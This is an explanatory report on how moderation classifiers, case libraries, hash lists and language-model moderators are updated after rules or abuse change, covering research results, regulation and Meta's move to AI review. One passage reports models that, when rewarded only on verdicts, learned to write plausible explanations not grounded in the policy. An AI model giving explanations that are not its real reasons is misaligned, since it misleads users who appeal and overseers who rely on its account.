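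| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

The fine-tuned model lost about as much as one would expect if it kept applying the old rules. It had been right on roughly 77% of posts. By the earlier formula, a rule change that affects a fifth of posts would lower that to 66% at most. Its recall after the change was 65.6%.

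CaseLaw's performance hardly fell after the change, but it had also received the new labels. If the library had the same share of affected posts as the whole dataset, moderators relabelled about 8,000 cases, which would take one person 16 weeks at 500 posts a week. A fairer test would have included the fine-tuned model retrained on the same 8,000 labels. Without that, the comparison partly measures how much labelling each system received. CaseLaw has other advantages that don't depend on this difference. It was seven points ahead before the change, relabelled cases take effect without a training run, and a reviewer can see which old decisions led to a verdict.

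The prompted model without examples should be the most direct test of editing a policy. Its accuracy barely changed on safe and low-risk posts but fell on higher-risk ones. On medium-risk posts, precision dropped from 52% to 40% and recall from 53% to 44%. On high-risk posts, both fell by about five points. But it isn't clear that the model received the text of the four exemptions. Lu and colleagues state that it received policy information, but also that they used the exemption rules only to construct the test. If the model never saw the exemptions, the result doesn't show how well an edited prompt works. Even under the original rules, the model was right only about half the time, which would make it a poor moderator whether or not it saw the exemptions.

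A case library takes work to build as well as to update. CaseLaw's macro F1 was 64% with 1,000 cases and 84% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69%, because common labels won votes just by being common. F1 fell about as much when three quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. On most platforms, most posts are acceptable, so a team has to choose which ones to save. NoteCap also needed its own training on 100,000 annotated posts.

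NoteCap makes the system more consistent. The researchers had several models describe the same posts five times. With GPT-6.1-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 12% of safe posts and 8% of the others, while with NoteCap they never changed. A user who posts the same thing twice should therefore get the same decision both times, which isn't guaranteed when a general-purpose model writes the description.

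### Training with fewer labels

A prompted model may not be accurate enough without training, which requires labeled examples. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples of a new standard. According to Liu and colleagues, training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months, and the rule may have changed again by then.

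Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce the number of labels needed for training. The model writes several answers for each example, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that earned the highest rewards. On three of Meta's moderation tasks, a model trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat one fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

On one task, training on 61 examples worked as well as training on 677, with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87. The researchers chose the 61 because an untrained model gave inconsistent answers when asked about them repeatedly. Finding such examples doesn't require labels, so after a rule change a team could find them first and have experts label only those. But the result comes from a single task and model, and the study didn't test whether a model trained on one version of a policy would follow a later edit.

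When the method based the reward only on the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some models learned to write plausible explanations that supported the right answer but had little basis in the policy. This would be a problem for a user who appeals, because the explanation might not be the real reason for the removal. Rewarding good reasoning helped. On one task, a change in rewards that included it raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61.

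Probabilities from these models are also hard to use with a threshold. The model's reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model states it, so nearly all probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. A platform that wants to remove only the clearest violations can't use these probabilities to separate them from the rest. On one task, the model caught only 5% of violations at 90% precision. This rose to 59% when the researchers had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then decide again.

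### Turning a policy into a small filter

A policy-conditioned moderator must reread the whole policy for every item. PAM, the method from Fatehkia and colleagues, uses the policy only during training. Language models write questions and answers that follow or break each rule, and other language models score them from 1 to 5. A small model then learns to predict the scores. After training, it gives a separate score for each of 17 rules without reading the policy.

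Fatehkia and colleagues compared PAM with policy-conditioned moderators on chatbot answers that people had labelled under four policies. The table shows F1 and the average time per answer, with reasoning switched on for the other models.

| Model | Suitable for under-13s | Respects vegans | Fits the local culture | Avoids medical advice | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
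| DynaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| DynaGuard, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Nemotron, 2025 version | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| PAM | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

PAM was best on two policies and close to the best on the other two. All the models had trouble with cultural norms, and human annotators often disagreed about them.

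Fatehkia and colleagues put PAM's speed advantage at 5 to 100 times, which matters most on large services. At Perspective API's peak of 500 million requests a day, a moderator that took 1.17 seconds per request would need about 6,800 machines if each handled one request at a time, compared with about 58 at 0.01 seconds. Real systems process many requests at once, so they would need fewer machines, but the ratio gives a sense of the difference in cost. Part of the speed difference comes from PAM's smaller size, since a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning took 0.05 seconds. Nemotron 3.5 is also much faster than the slowest models in the table, at about 0.03 seconds for text with a custom policy, though Singh and colleagues measured it separately.

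An edited rule has no effect on PAM until someone generates new examples and retrains it, so PAM suits rules that rarely change. Retraining this way needs no human labels, although the researchers recommend that people check some of the generated instructions and scoring guides. A platform could also use both kinds of moderator, relying on the slower one for a new rule until a small filter is ready.

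### Learning from users' corrections

Sometimes a team discovers an unwritten rule only when users complain. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google that turns such complaints into written guidance without changing the underlying model. Another language model reads the reported mistakes and writes general rules from them, such as one stating that sharing public information is acceptable. Where similar cases have opposite labels, it writes narrower rules for each label.

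A rule based on one complaint could easily be wrong, so LiSA keeps count of how often each general rule turns out to be right (s) or wrong (c). It estimates the rule's reliability with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

reliability ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

LiSA uses a rule only if a cautious estimate, taken from the low end of this distribution, is high enough. If the estimate is the 10th percentile, for example, a rule that has been right once and never wrong gets 0.32, while one that has been right 20 times and never wrong gets 0.90 because there is more evidence for it.

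Kim and colleagues used tests about privacy and harmful AI agents to simulate several days of use. The table shows average macro F1 on the last day.

| System | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules, no check on evidence | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

These results are promising, but the simulation was easier than moderating a real platform. The system received a report on every mistake it made during the day, whereas most people who see abuse never report it. The wrong reports were also random. An organised campaign would produce false reports that agree with each other, so a rule based on them could quickly gather enough evidence to pass LiSA's check. The tests also didn't include social media posts, where a complaint may reflect dislike of someone's opinion.

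### What an edited rule can't teach

Editing a policy is a remedy for label drift, but new slang can cause errors even when the policy needs no correction. Suppose a forum bans insults based on people's political views, and users start calling their opponents "gammon". The rule covers this, but the moderator interprets the word as meaning ham and misses the insult.

The team can add a note to the policy explaining the new meaning, with one hostile example and one about food. This takes effect immediately and needs no training, but someone has to notice the term first. If the team adds hundreds of notes, every check becomes slower and more expensive, and the model may overlook the relevant one. Letting the model search online for unfamiliar terms, as in the study of Chinese slang, keeps the policy shorter but depends on someone having explained the term there.

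The alternatives to a written policy also require knowledge of a word's new meaning. CaseLaw can store a labelled post that uses "gammon" as an insult, but if its frozen models represent the word as food, a new post using the insult may retrieve old posts about cooking. Retraining PAM wouldn't help unless someone supplied examples of the new meaning, because language models write its training data and can't include a meaning they haven't learned.

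## Why does matching known images miss new memes?

Hash matching, an older tool for moderating images, finds copies of banned images without interpreting what a post means. The platform turns each image its reviewers have banned into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares every upload with the stored list. This is fast and takes little computation. But a meme can repeat a banned joke with a different picture, which won't match anything on the list.

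### How PDQ makes a fingerprint

A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash is similar for pictures that look alike. One example is PDQ, which Facebook released publicly in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). The documentation for a version in the programming language Go, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), lists the steps:

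1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Smooth it and shrink it again, to 64 × 64.
3. Describe the result as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark, using a discrete cosine transform. Keep the strengths of 256 broad patterns and discard the fine detail.
4. Find the median of the 256 strengths. Write 1 for each strength above it and 0 for each of the others.

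Suppose there were only four strengths: 9, −2, 4 and 1. The median is 2.5, so the hash is 1010. Resaving the picture at lower quality might change the strengths to 8.8, −2.1, 4.3 and 1.2, but the hash would still be 1010. A bit changes only when a strength crosses the median.

To compare two images, the system counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating 31 or fewer differing bits as a match. It also recommends discarding hashes of images with too little detail, such as a nearly blank picture.

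Other sources give slightly different limits. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry use 30 in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), and *PIXELMOD* (2024) gives 32. The difference between 30 and 31 hardly matters, because two good hashes always differ in an even number of bits. This is because the median splits the strengths in half, so each good hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros.

Unrelated images differ in about 128 of the 256 bits on average, but many pictures share a layout, such as a face against a plain background, which makes false matches more likely than they would be if the bits were random. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 bits, so a distance of 31 would be 12 standard deviations below the average and false matches would almost never happen. Yet *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, shows unrelated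 pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit. Those hashes came from pHash, the older 64-bit method that inspired PDQ, so PDQ may do better. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people check possible matches, which adds to the cost.

### Three versions of one joke

Suppose reviewers ban a meme that combines a photo of a crowded boat with a caption insulting refugees, and users then upload three related posts. The distances in the table are invented.

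| New post | Differing bits | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same meme, recompressed | 2 | Yes | The broad pattern of light and dark is almost unchanged |
| The same photo with a new caption | 14 | Yes | The caption changes only a small part of the pattern |
| A drawing of an airport queue with the same insult | 126 | No | The picture is different, although the joke is the same |

The first two distances are typical of what Dalins and colleagues found when they tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. When they converted images to another file format, 99.96% of the copies stayed within 30 bits of the original, and about 95% had exactly the same hash. When they added a short word in a corner, the great majority of copies stayed within 20 bits. A long caption could change more of the hash.

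If the photo had a new caption, PDQ would still match it, whatever the caption said. If a charity used the same photo to ask for donations to a rescue service, the platform could remove its appeal as a copy of the insult, because the hash contains almost no information about the difference between the two.

A match limit high enough to catch the airport drawing, at a distance of 126, would also match nearly half of all unrelated images. *PIXELMOD* cites research on WhatsApp images that used a limit of 40. A smaller increase like this can help catch heavily edited copies of the same picture, at the risk of more false matches, but it doesn't help with a new picture.

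### When the list itself is wrong

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon that resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images connected with criminal organisations. Meta can check old posts as well as new uploads against its banks, so the system could find the comment even though it had been viewed only three times.

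Meta had two safeguards against such mistakes. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, and an alert flagged banked images with many successful appeals. Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 times (98%). The alert reached Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta had rejected the appeal from the user in this case, citing a different rule from the one it had used for the removal, but later agreed that the cartoon broke neither rule.

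A classifier can also repeat a mistake, but a wrong hash is easier to identify because every appeal concerns the same entry. Suppose users win 10% of appeals when a banked image does break the rules, and reviewers decide each case independently. The chance of five successful appeals in a row against such an image would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Meta could have suspended the entry after five successful appeals instead of letting the number reach 210.

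The full scale of the error is not public because Meta barred the Board from publishing its count of the removals. Meta also had no measure of its banks' accuracy for each policy. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said some teams were building ways to flag such images for another review, and that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

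Banks can also go out of date when a platform loosens a rule, because images banked under the old version stay until someone removes them. This is label drift, but it should be easier to fix in a bank than in a classifier, since deleting an entry takes effect without retraining.

### How memes change

Many memes start from a template, a familiar picture that people reuse with their own text. The caption, target and occasion can change while the template stays the same, and people also edit the picture itself. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022) tested image matching on memes from Reddit and found them harder to match than artificially altered photos, partly because some users had changed far more than the text.

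Researchers found about 3,300 variants of the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, in posts from 4chan, a largely anonymous forum. Some variants were linked to particular countries, people or organisations. The researchers used learned representations to compare images and text by meaning, and intended the method to find new variants for moderators to check. A platform wouldn't necessarily need 3,300 hashes to cover them all, because some variants may be similar enough to match the same hash. But it would need a new hash whenever someone made a variant that didn't match an existing one.

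A meme can also be hostile when its text and picture are each harmless on their own. "Time to take out the trash" is harmless above a photo of rubbish bins, and a photo of refugees is harmless in a news report, but putting that caption on the photo of refugees dehumanises them. A classifier that checks the text and the picture separately could pass both.

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 tested whether models could combine a meme's picture and text. Its dataset includes 8,500 memes for training and 1,000 for testing. Researchers scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would get 50%. The fourth-placed entry, described in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020), reached 80.5%. Part of its improvement came from showing the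 models more contrasting examples, so that they had to use both picture and text.

By 2023, Mei, Chen and colleagues had reached 87.0% on the same dataset in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*. They trained a model to place memes with similar meanings close together, even if the pictures differ, and to separate hateful memes from harmless ones that look much the same. Their system can classify a new meme by comparing it with labelled examples, and developers can update it by adding examples without retraining. It works more like the case library in the previous section than like a hash list, and it shares the library's weakness with jokes that are new to the model.

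*Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave a model related memes along with the one it had to judge and asked it to reason about how the meme had evolved. This improved results on three public datasets, including Hateful Memes.

### Tests on newly made memes

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can judge a meme without an earlier copy of it. But good results on an old dataset may not carry over to new memes. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 memes to test this. They started with 500 base memes covering 25 techniques, such as sarcasm and visual metaphor, and made ten versions of each, changing only the group it was about. The table shows macro F1 in points. The last two rows are calculated from the share of hateful memes in each test set.

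| Model or program | Hateful Memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |
| Program that guesses at random | 50 | 49 |
| Program that flags everything | 33 | 40 |

All three models scored about the same as random guessing on the new memes. GPT-5-mini was right 58% of the time, less than the 67% a program would get by flagging every meme.

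Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models learn shortcuts specific to the older datasets. That is plausible, but the new memes were also deliberately difficult, because the researchers chose techniques that models were known to handle badly. The drop of more than 20 points for GPT-5-mini therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when ordinary memes change. The models tested are also small, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

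The researchers used 500 of the new memes to learn adjustments to Qwen-3's internal activity, without changing the model's weights. This raised the fine-tuned version's score on the other 4,500 memes from 45.5 to 74.5 and slightly improved its score on Hateful Memes. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights on the same 500 memes raised the score only to 46.3. The same four people made and labelled all 5,000 memes, so some of the gain may come from learning their style. Adjusting a model's internal activity also requires access to it, which companies usually don't give to customers.

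In the remaining errors, models missed hate phrased as praise or irony, and they flagged anti-hate memes because those memes contained hostile words alongside the name of a group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found similar problems in models' explanations of their decisions. Some models reached the correct verdict through faulty reasoning, so even a correct answer may not mean that a model understood the joke. An image moderator given a written policy on what to ban still has to understand a meme to apply that policy.

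### AI-generated images

A hash list can't contain a picture that an image generator has just made, because no earlier copy exists. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram account that posted an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review and then closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image and added it to a bank of images for matching only after the Oversight Board took up the case. Matching could then find copies of that image, but not a newly generated image of the same woman.

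The number of different images sets a limit on what matching can do. If N posts contain n different images, and none of the images is close enough to match another, then

largest number of posts that matching can catch = N − n.

Matching can only catch an image that is already on the list, so it misses at least the first post of each new image. Out of 5,000 abusive posts, it can catch up to 4,999 if they all contain the same new image, up to 4,000 if they contain 1,000 different ones, and none if every post has a different image. The first two figures would be lower in practice, because finding each new image and adding it to the list takes time.

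This matters most for child sexual abuse material. *CaseLinker* (2026) says hash systems are highly effective at finding known abuse images but unable to detect new ones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material, has reported a sharp increase in AI-generated abuse videos, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. A classifier, a user report or some other method must detect each new video before its hash can be used to find copies.

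### Where copies are the main problem

Hash matching works best when the copying itself causes much of the harm. People whose intimate images are shared without their consent often have to report the same picture repeatedly, and a hash list can stop repeat uploads after the first report. Platforms can also block known child abuse images without making another reviewer look at them. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes how matching flagged millions of copies of known false claims, which left fact-checkers free to look for new ones.

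Captions also cause much less difficulty for these uses. A child abuse image is illegal whatever text accompanies it, whereas the same meme may appear in a hateful post and in a news article about hate. Acting automatically on a match is therefore safer for abuse material than for memes, provided the entry on the list is correct.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, already expected high-risk services to use hash matching for child abuse images. In May 2026 it decided to extend this to intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). The measure covers high-risk services that mainly host pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It also covers large medium-risk services.

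Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) addresses several of the failures in the Colombian case. Under the draft, services should update their hash lists regularly, take reasonable steps to remove wrong entries, and review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months. If nobody has verified a hash, the service must review the first post that matches it. The draft also distinguishes wrong matches from wrong entries. If a harmless picture matches only because it resembles a banked image, the entry may still be correct, so the service shouldn't delete it for that reason alone.

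By late November 2026, Ofcom had opened two investigations into suspected failures to comply and was writing to more than 1,000 services about their obligations. It also proposed that services remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. That would help with new images, because a victim's report may be the first warning a platform gets about them.

A further package of measures, announced on 16 November, extends hash matching for child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that the package also requires relevant services to match known terrorist content. All file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms will also have to use automated tools to look for previously unknown child abuse material. Ofcom expects these measures to take effect from early 2027, subject to Parliament's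 approval.

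## How do platforms and AI companies organise the updating?

Retraining is one step in updating a classifier. People first have to find the new abuse, decide whether a rule covers it, write guidance and label examples. After training, the team has to test the new version, run it alongside the live one without applying its decisions, release it, monitor appeals and sometimes roll it back. The human work before training can take months, while an automated retraining run can take less than a day.

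### From a new code to a labelled example

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* describes an EU report that highlights platforms' use of automated systems to detect emoji codes for drug sales. As a hypothetical example, drug sellers on a video platform might start using a lemon emoji as a code for their product.

The platform first has to notice the coded language. If its staff review only flagged videos, they will probably miss it, and the first sign may be a call from a journalist. Companies rarely disclose how long discovery takes. Meta reports that in the last quarter of 2025 it found a covert Iranian network that had begun targeting English speakers that summer, so discovery could have taken anywhere from a few weeks to about half a year.

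Policy staff then decide whether an existing rule covers the new abuse. The platform already bans drug sales, so the lemon needs no new rule, but a new kind of sexual deepfake might. If nobody settles this, reviewers will make contradictory decisions about nearly identical posts.

The next step is to write guidance that separates sellers from cooks, for example by telling annotators to look for a price or a delivery area. Annotators traditionally test a draft policy by inventing awkward cases for it, according to Palla and colleagues. Vague guidance leads to disagreement between annotators, which a team can measure by giving several of them the same posts.

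The next step is labelling, where the most common problem is too few relevant examples. The new classifier may then score well on an old test set but still miss the new language or abuse it was meant to catch.

### How OpenAI chose what to label

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, give a detailed account of how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service. OpenAI's methods have probably changed since, but the problems are still relevant. The team repeatedly selected new examples from live traffic in three steps:

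1. Take a large random sample, mask personal information and score the texts with the current classifier.
2. Select some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Adjust the selection so that common kinds of traffic don't crowd out rare ones. Each group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only 10 times the weight.

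The researchers tested this process in three rounds, labelling about 2,000 texts in each. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. For hate speech that included threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, so 6,000 labelled texts would include about 40 examples if selected by this method and about two if chosen at random.

Labels from OpenAI's own traffic were also much more useful than public datasets. The researchers measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 on self-harm in live traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and then adding 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic raised it to 0.62.

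But the selection method relies on the current classifier, so lemon posts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter the training data only through the random part of the sample.

OpenAI's checks on its annotators had a similar weakness. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier had given a probability above 50%. This was more informative than measuring overall agreement, because an annotator who never used the label for threatening hate speech would still be right more than 99% of the time. But if the annotators and the classifier both missed coded language, the auditors probably wouldn't see it.

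To find wrong labels, the team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to predict the labels in the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the labels that didn't match the predictions. If more than 30% of those were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts with mismatches. After a rule change, this method could flag correct new labels as mistakes, because the old labels would still outnumber them. Relabelling everything would solve that, but Palla and colleagues say it is often impractical.

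### Training, testing and release

Once the labels are ready, engineers retrain the classifier, or policy staff edit the text given to a policy-conditioned moderator. The usual failure is overcorrection. For example, a classifier retrained to catch "lemons" as a code word for drugs may start flagging recipes. OpenAI's classifier similarly gave higher hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of the hateful training examples came from datasets of short tweets.

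A good test therefore includes harmless posts with the new term as well as new and old abuse. Without the old abuse, a team won't notice if the classifier has become worse at detecting it. Before releasing each new version, OpenAI's staff tried to fool the classifier themselves, and this is how they found the "#" problem. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that this approach wouldn't scale.

Meta compares a new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and says it deploys the system only after the system consistently outperforms current methods. But a system can do better on average and still do worse in one language or on one kind of abuse, so a team needs to check the results for each language and each kind of abuse separately.

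In a silent run, the new version scores live posts, but the platform acts only on the old version's scores. Suppose that in a million posts, the new version flags 3,000 that the old one doesn't, and the old version flags 1,000 that the new one doesn't. The team labels 300 posts from each group and finds that 60% of the first sample and 50% of the second break the rules. The new version therefore catches about 1,300 more violating posts (1,800 − 500) and wrongly flags about 700 more acceptable ones (1,200 − 500).

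This comparison needs only 600 labels, far fewer than a recall audit, because the team can ignore posts that both versions classify the same way. But it can't reveal abuse that both versions miss, or show how sellers will respond, since they have no reason to change their emoji until their posts start disappearing.

Companies limit the damage from a mistake by releasing a new version to a small share of users first. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period". If false positives doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%, so a team needs daily figures to notice this kind of bug quickly.

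After release, a rise in successful appeals from people who post recipes would suggest that the classifier is removing too much. Appeals don't measure the drug sales that the classifier misses, and the usual mistake is to treat a lack of appeals as evidence that it is working well.

To roll back an update, the team needs the previous model, its threshold and its policy text. Rolling back prevents further mistakes from the update, but it doesn't restore posts already removed or cancel penalties, so appeals will continue until someone reverses those decisions. If the rules have changed in the meantime, the old version will also enforce outdated rules.

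### How long does each change take?

The table combines figures from company documents and research. They measure different parts of the process, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Change | Documented time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blocklist or hash entry | Not documented | | |
| Remove a wrong hash entry | At least a month | Time after an alert reached Meta's engineers, in the Colombian cartoon case | Oversight Board |
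| Change a threshold | Not documented | | |
| Edit a policy that a model reads | Not documented | | |
| Collect a few thousand expert labels | Usually several months | Expanding from a few hundred initial labels | Liu and colleagues |
| Retrain a classifier for a new threat | 16 to 24 hours | Sangfor's automated process, excluding the time before anyone notices the threat | Ming and colleagues |
| Adjust safeguard classifiers | Often 1 to 10 days, but weeks or months for a fundamental weakness | Time after someone finds a way past them | Anthropic |
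| Retrain the main AI model | No measured time | Refusal training is often months behind new jailbreaks | Piet and colleagues |

Figures are missing for the changes that should be quickest. A computer can apply a new threshold almost immediately, as Meta's emergency threshold cuts in 2023 illustrate, but a company may take days to approve and test it.

Expert labelling is slow partly because the first labels are often wrong. Liu and colleagues report that each round of review and correction adds several weeks, and that expanding from a few hundred labels to a few thousand costs at least ten times as much. Sangfor avoids most of this work by having language models write the training examples.

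None of these companies publishes an exact update frequency. Meta says that it continuously evaluates its deployed models and can adjust them quickly, but its 2026 account doesn't give a retraining frequency. Markov and colleagues describe OpenAI's data checks as periodic without giving an interval. Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 10 days is a response time, not an update frequency. Sangfor comes closest, with about one new threat every four days. Pinterest runs daily audits, but those measure prevalence and don't necessarily lead to retraining.

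### What can outsiders check?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation as well as the accuracy indicators described earlier, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out common reporting templates, and platforms have had to collect data for them since July 2025. The largest platforms report every six months and have two months to publish each report. The first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

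These figures can include accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. The errors they capture depend on which decisions a platform checks. The table uses the classifier from the first section, whose recall falls from 80% to 65%. It assumes that the platform removes everything the classifier flags and that 100 users successfully appeal in each period.

| What the platform calculates | Before | After |
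|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, as a share of all posts | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Removals that nobody overturned on appeal | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Removals that were correct | 45% | 40% |
| Violating posts that the classifier caught | 80% | 65% |

A platform could plausibly call any of the first three figures "accuracy", but none of them falls by more than five points. Only recall directly shows how much more abuse the classifier misses, and estimating it requires a large audit.

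An accurate recall figure can hide a decline if it covers too long a period or too many kinds of abuse. Suppose a classifier's recall is 80% from July to September and 65% from October to December, and the team repairs it on 1 January. If both quarters had the same number of violations, a report covering the six months would give recall as 72.5%, and the platform could publish it two months after the repair. If the 15-point fall affected only hate speech, and that made up 2% of violations, overall recall would fall by only 0.3 points.

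A change in how a platform calculates a figure can also look like a change in the classifier. The regulation lets platforms publish corrected reports when they make such a change or find errors. They must mark each version clearly and keep all versions public for at least five years, so outsiders can still compare them.

Meta also publishes a global error figure, and says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. The actual number may be much lower, in which case mistakes could increase substantially and still be under 0.1%.

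Independent dispute bodies also review individual platform decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies examined more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. As with appeals, people choose which decisions to dispute, so the 52% isn't an error rate for all moderation, and it could change just because people bring different kinds of cases.

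### From human reviewers to language models

Meta has used AI for years alongside human moderators from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, it announced that it would move to AI-first enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had taken over about half of its human review requests, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* reported these figures, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

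Automating some of this work has clear benefits. Meta (2026) says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. It also says it can add capacity in any language when needed, which could help in a crisis like that of May 2021, when Meta had too few Hebrew and Arabic reviewers. Automation can also spare people from repeatedly looking at graphic content. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

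Meta also says its systems can adapt to rapidly changing slang and code words, but it gives weak evidence for this. In its example, the AI recognised a fake shopping site from a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This is useful for fighting scams, but it doesn't test whether the system can recognise a new insult.

Meta employees describe a less successful transition to AI moderation. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The Guardian*, reports that layoffs cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds. Workers said the AI had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they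 no longer existed. In that situation, an alert may not reach anyone who can act on it.

Meta responded that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, and AI doubles that rate in languages that account for 5% of decisions. The overall rate would still fall by 13% if the rate in the other languages fell by 19%. Results for each language would show whether this is happening, but Meta gave only averages.

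Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. The increase is a reason to investigate the new systems, but more people may have reported takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't show which takedowns were wrong or whether AI caused them.

Some of the cuts may affect the updating process. OKdiario's *Meta acelera con la IA y prescinde de cientos que la entrenaron* reports that 720 jobs, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, were at risk at Covalen, a contractor for Meta in Dublin. Annotators there checked the output of Meta's models against the company's rules and wrote prompts meant to make the models produce banned content. If Meta doesn't replace that work, it will have fewer people to label new abuse and test the next version.

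Meta has also automated some of the checks on its own product changes. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* describes internal documents with a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, including those for new safety features. This could speed up useful updates, but it could also remove people who might have noticed bad ones.

Meta is also changing its moderation model. According to heise online, Meta had used Google's Gemini and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The new model may apply the same rules differently, so Meta needs to repeat its tests for each language and type of abuse. Some employees said the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes.

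Replacing reviewers also reduces the supply of training data. Meta trained its language models partly on people's decisions in appeals. As people decide fewer cases, they produce fewer new labels, and more of those labels come from unusually difficult cases. A platform can reduce this problem by still sending people a random sample of ordinary decisions, including posts that the AI left up.
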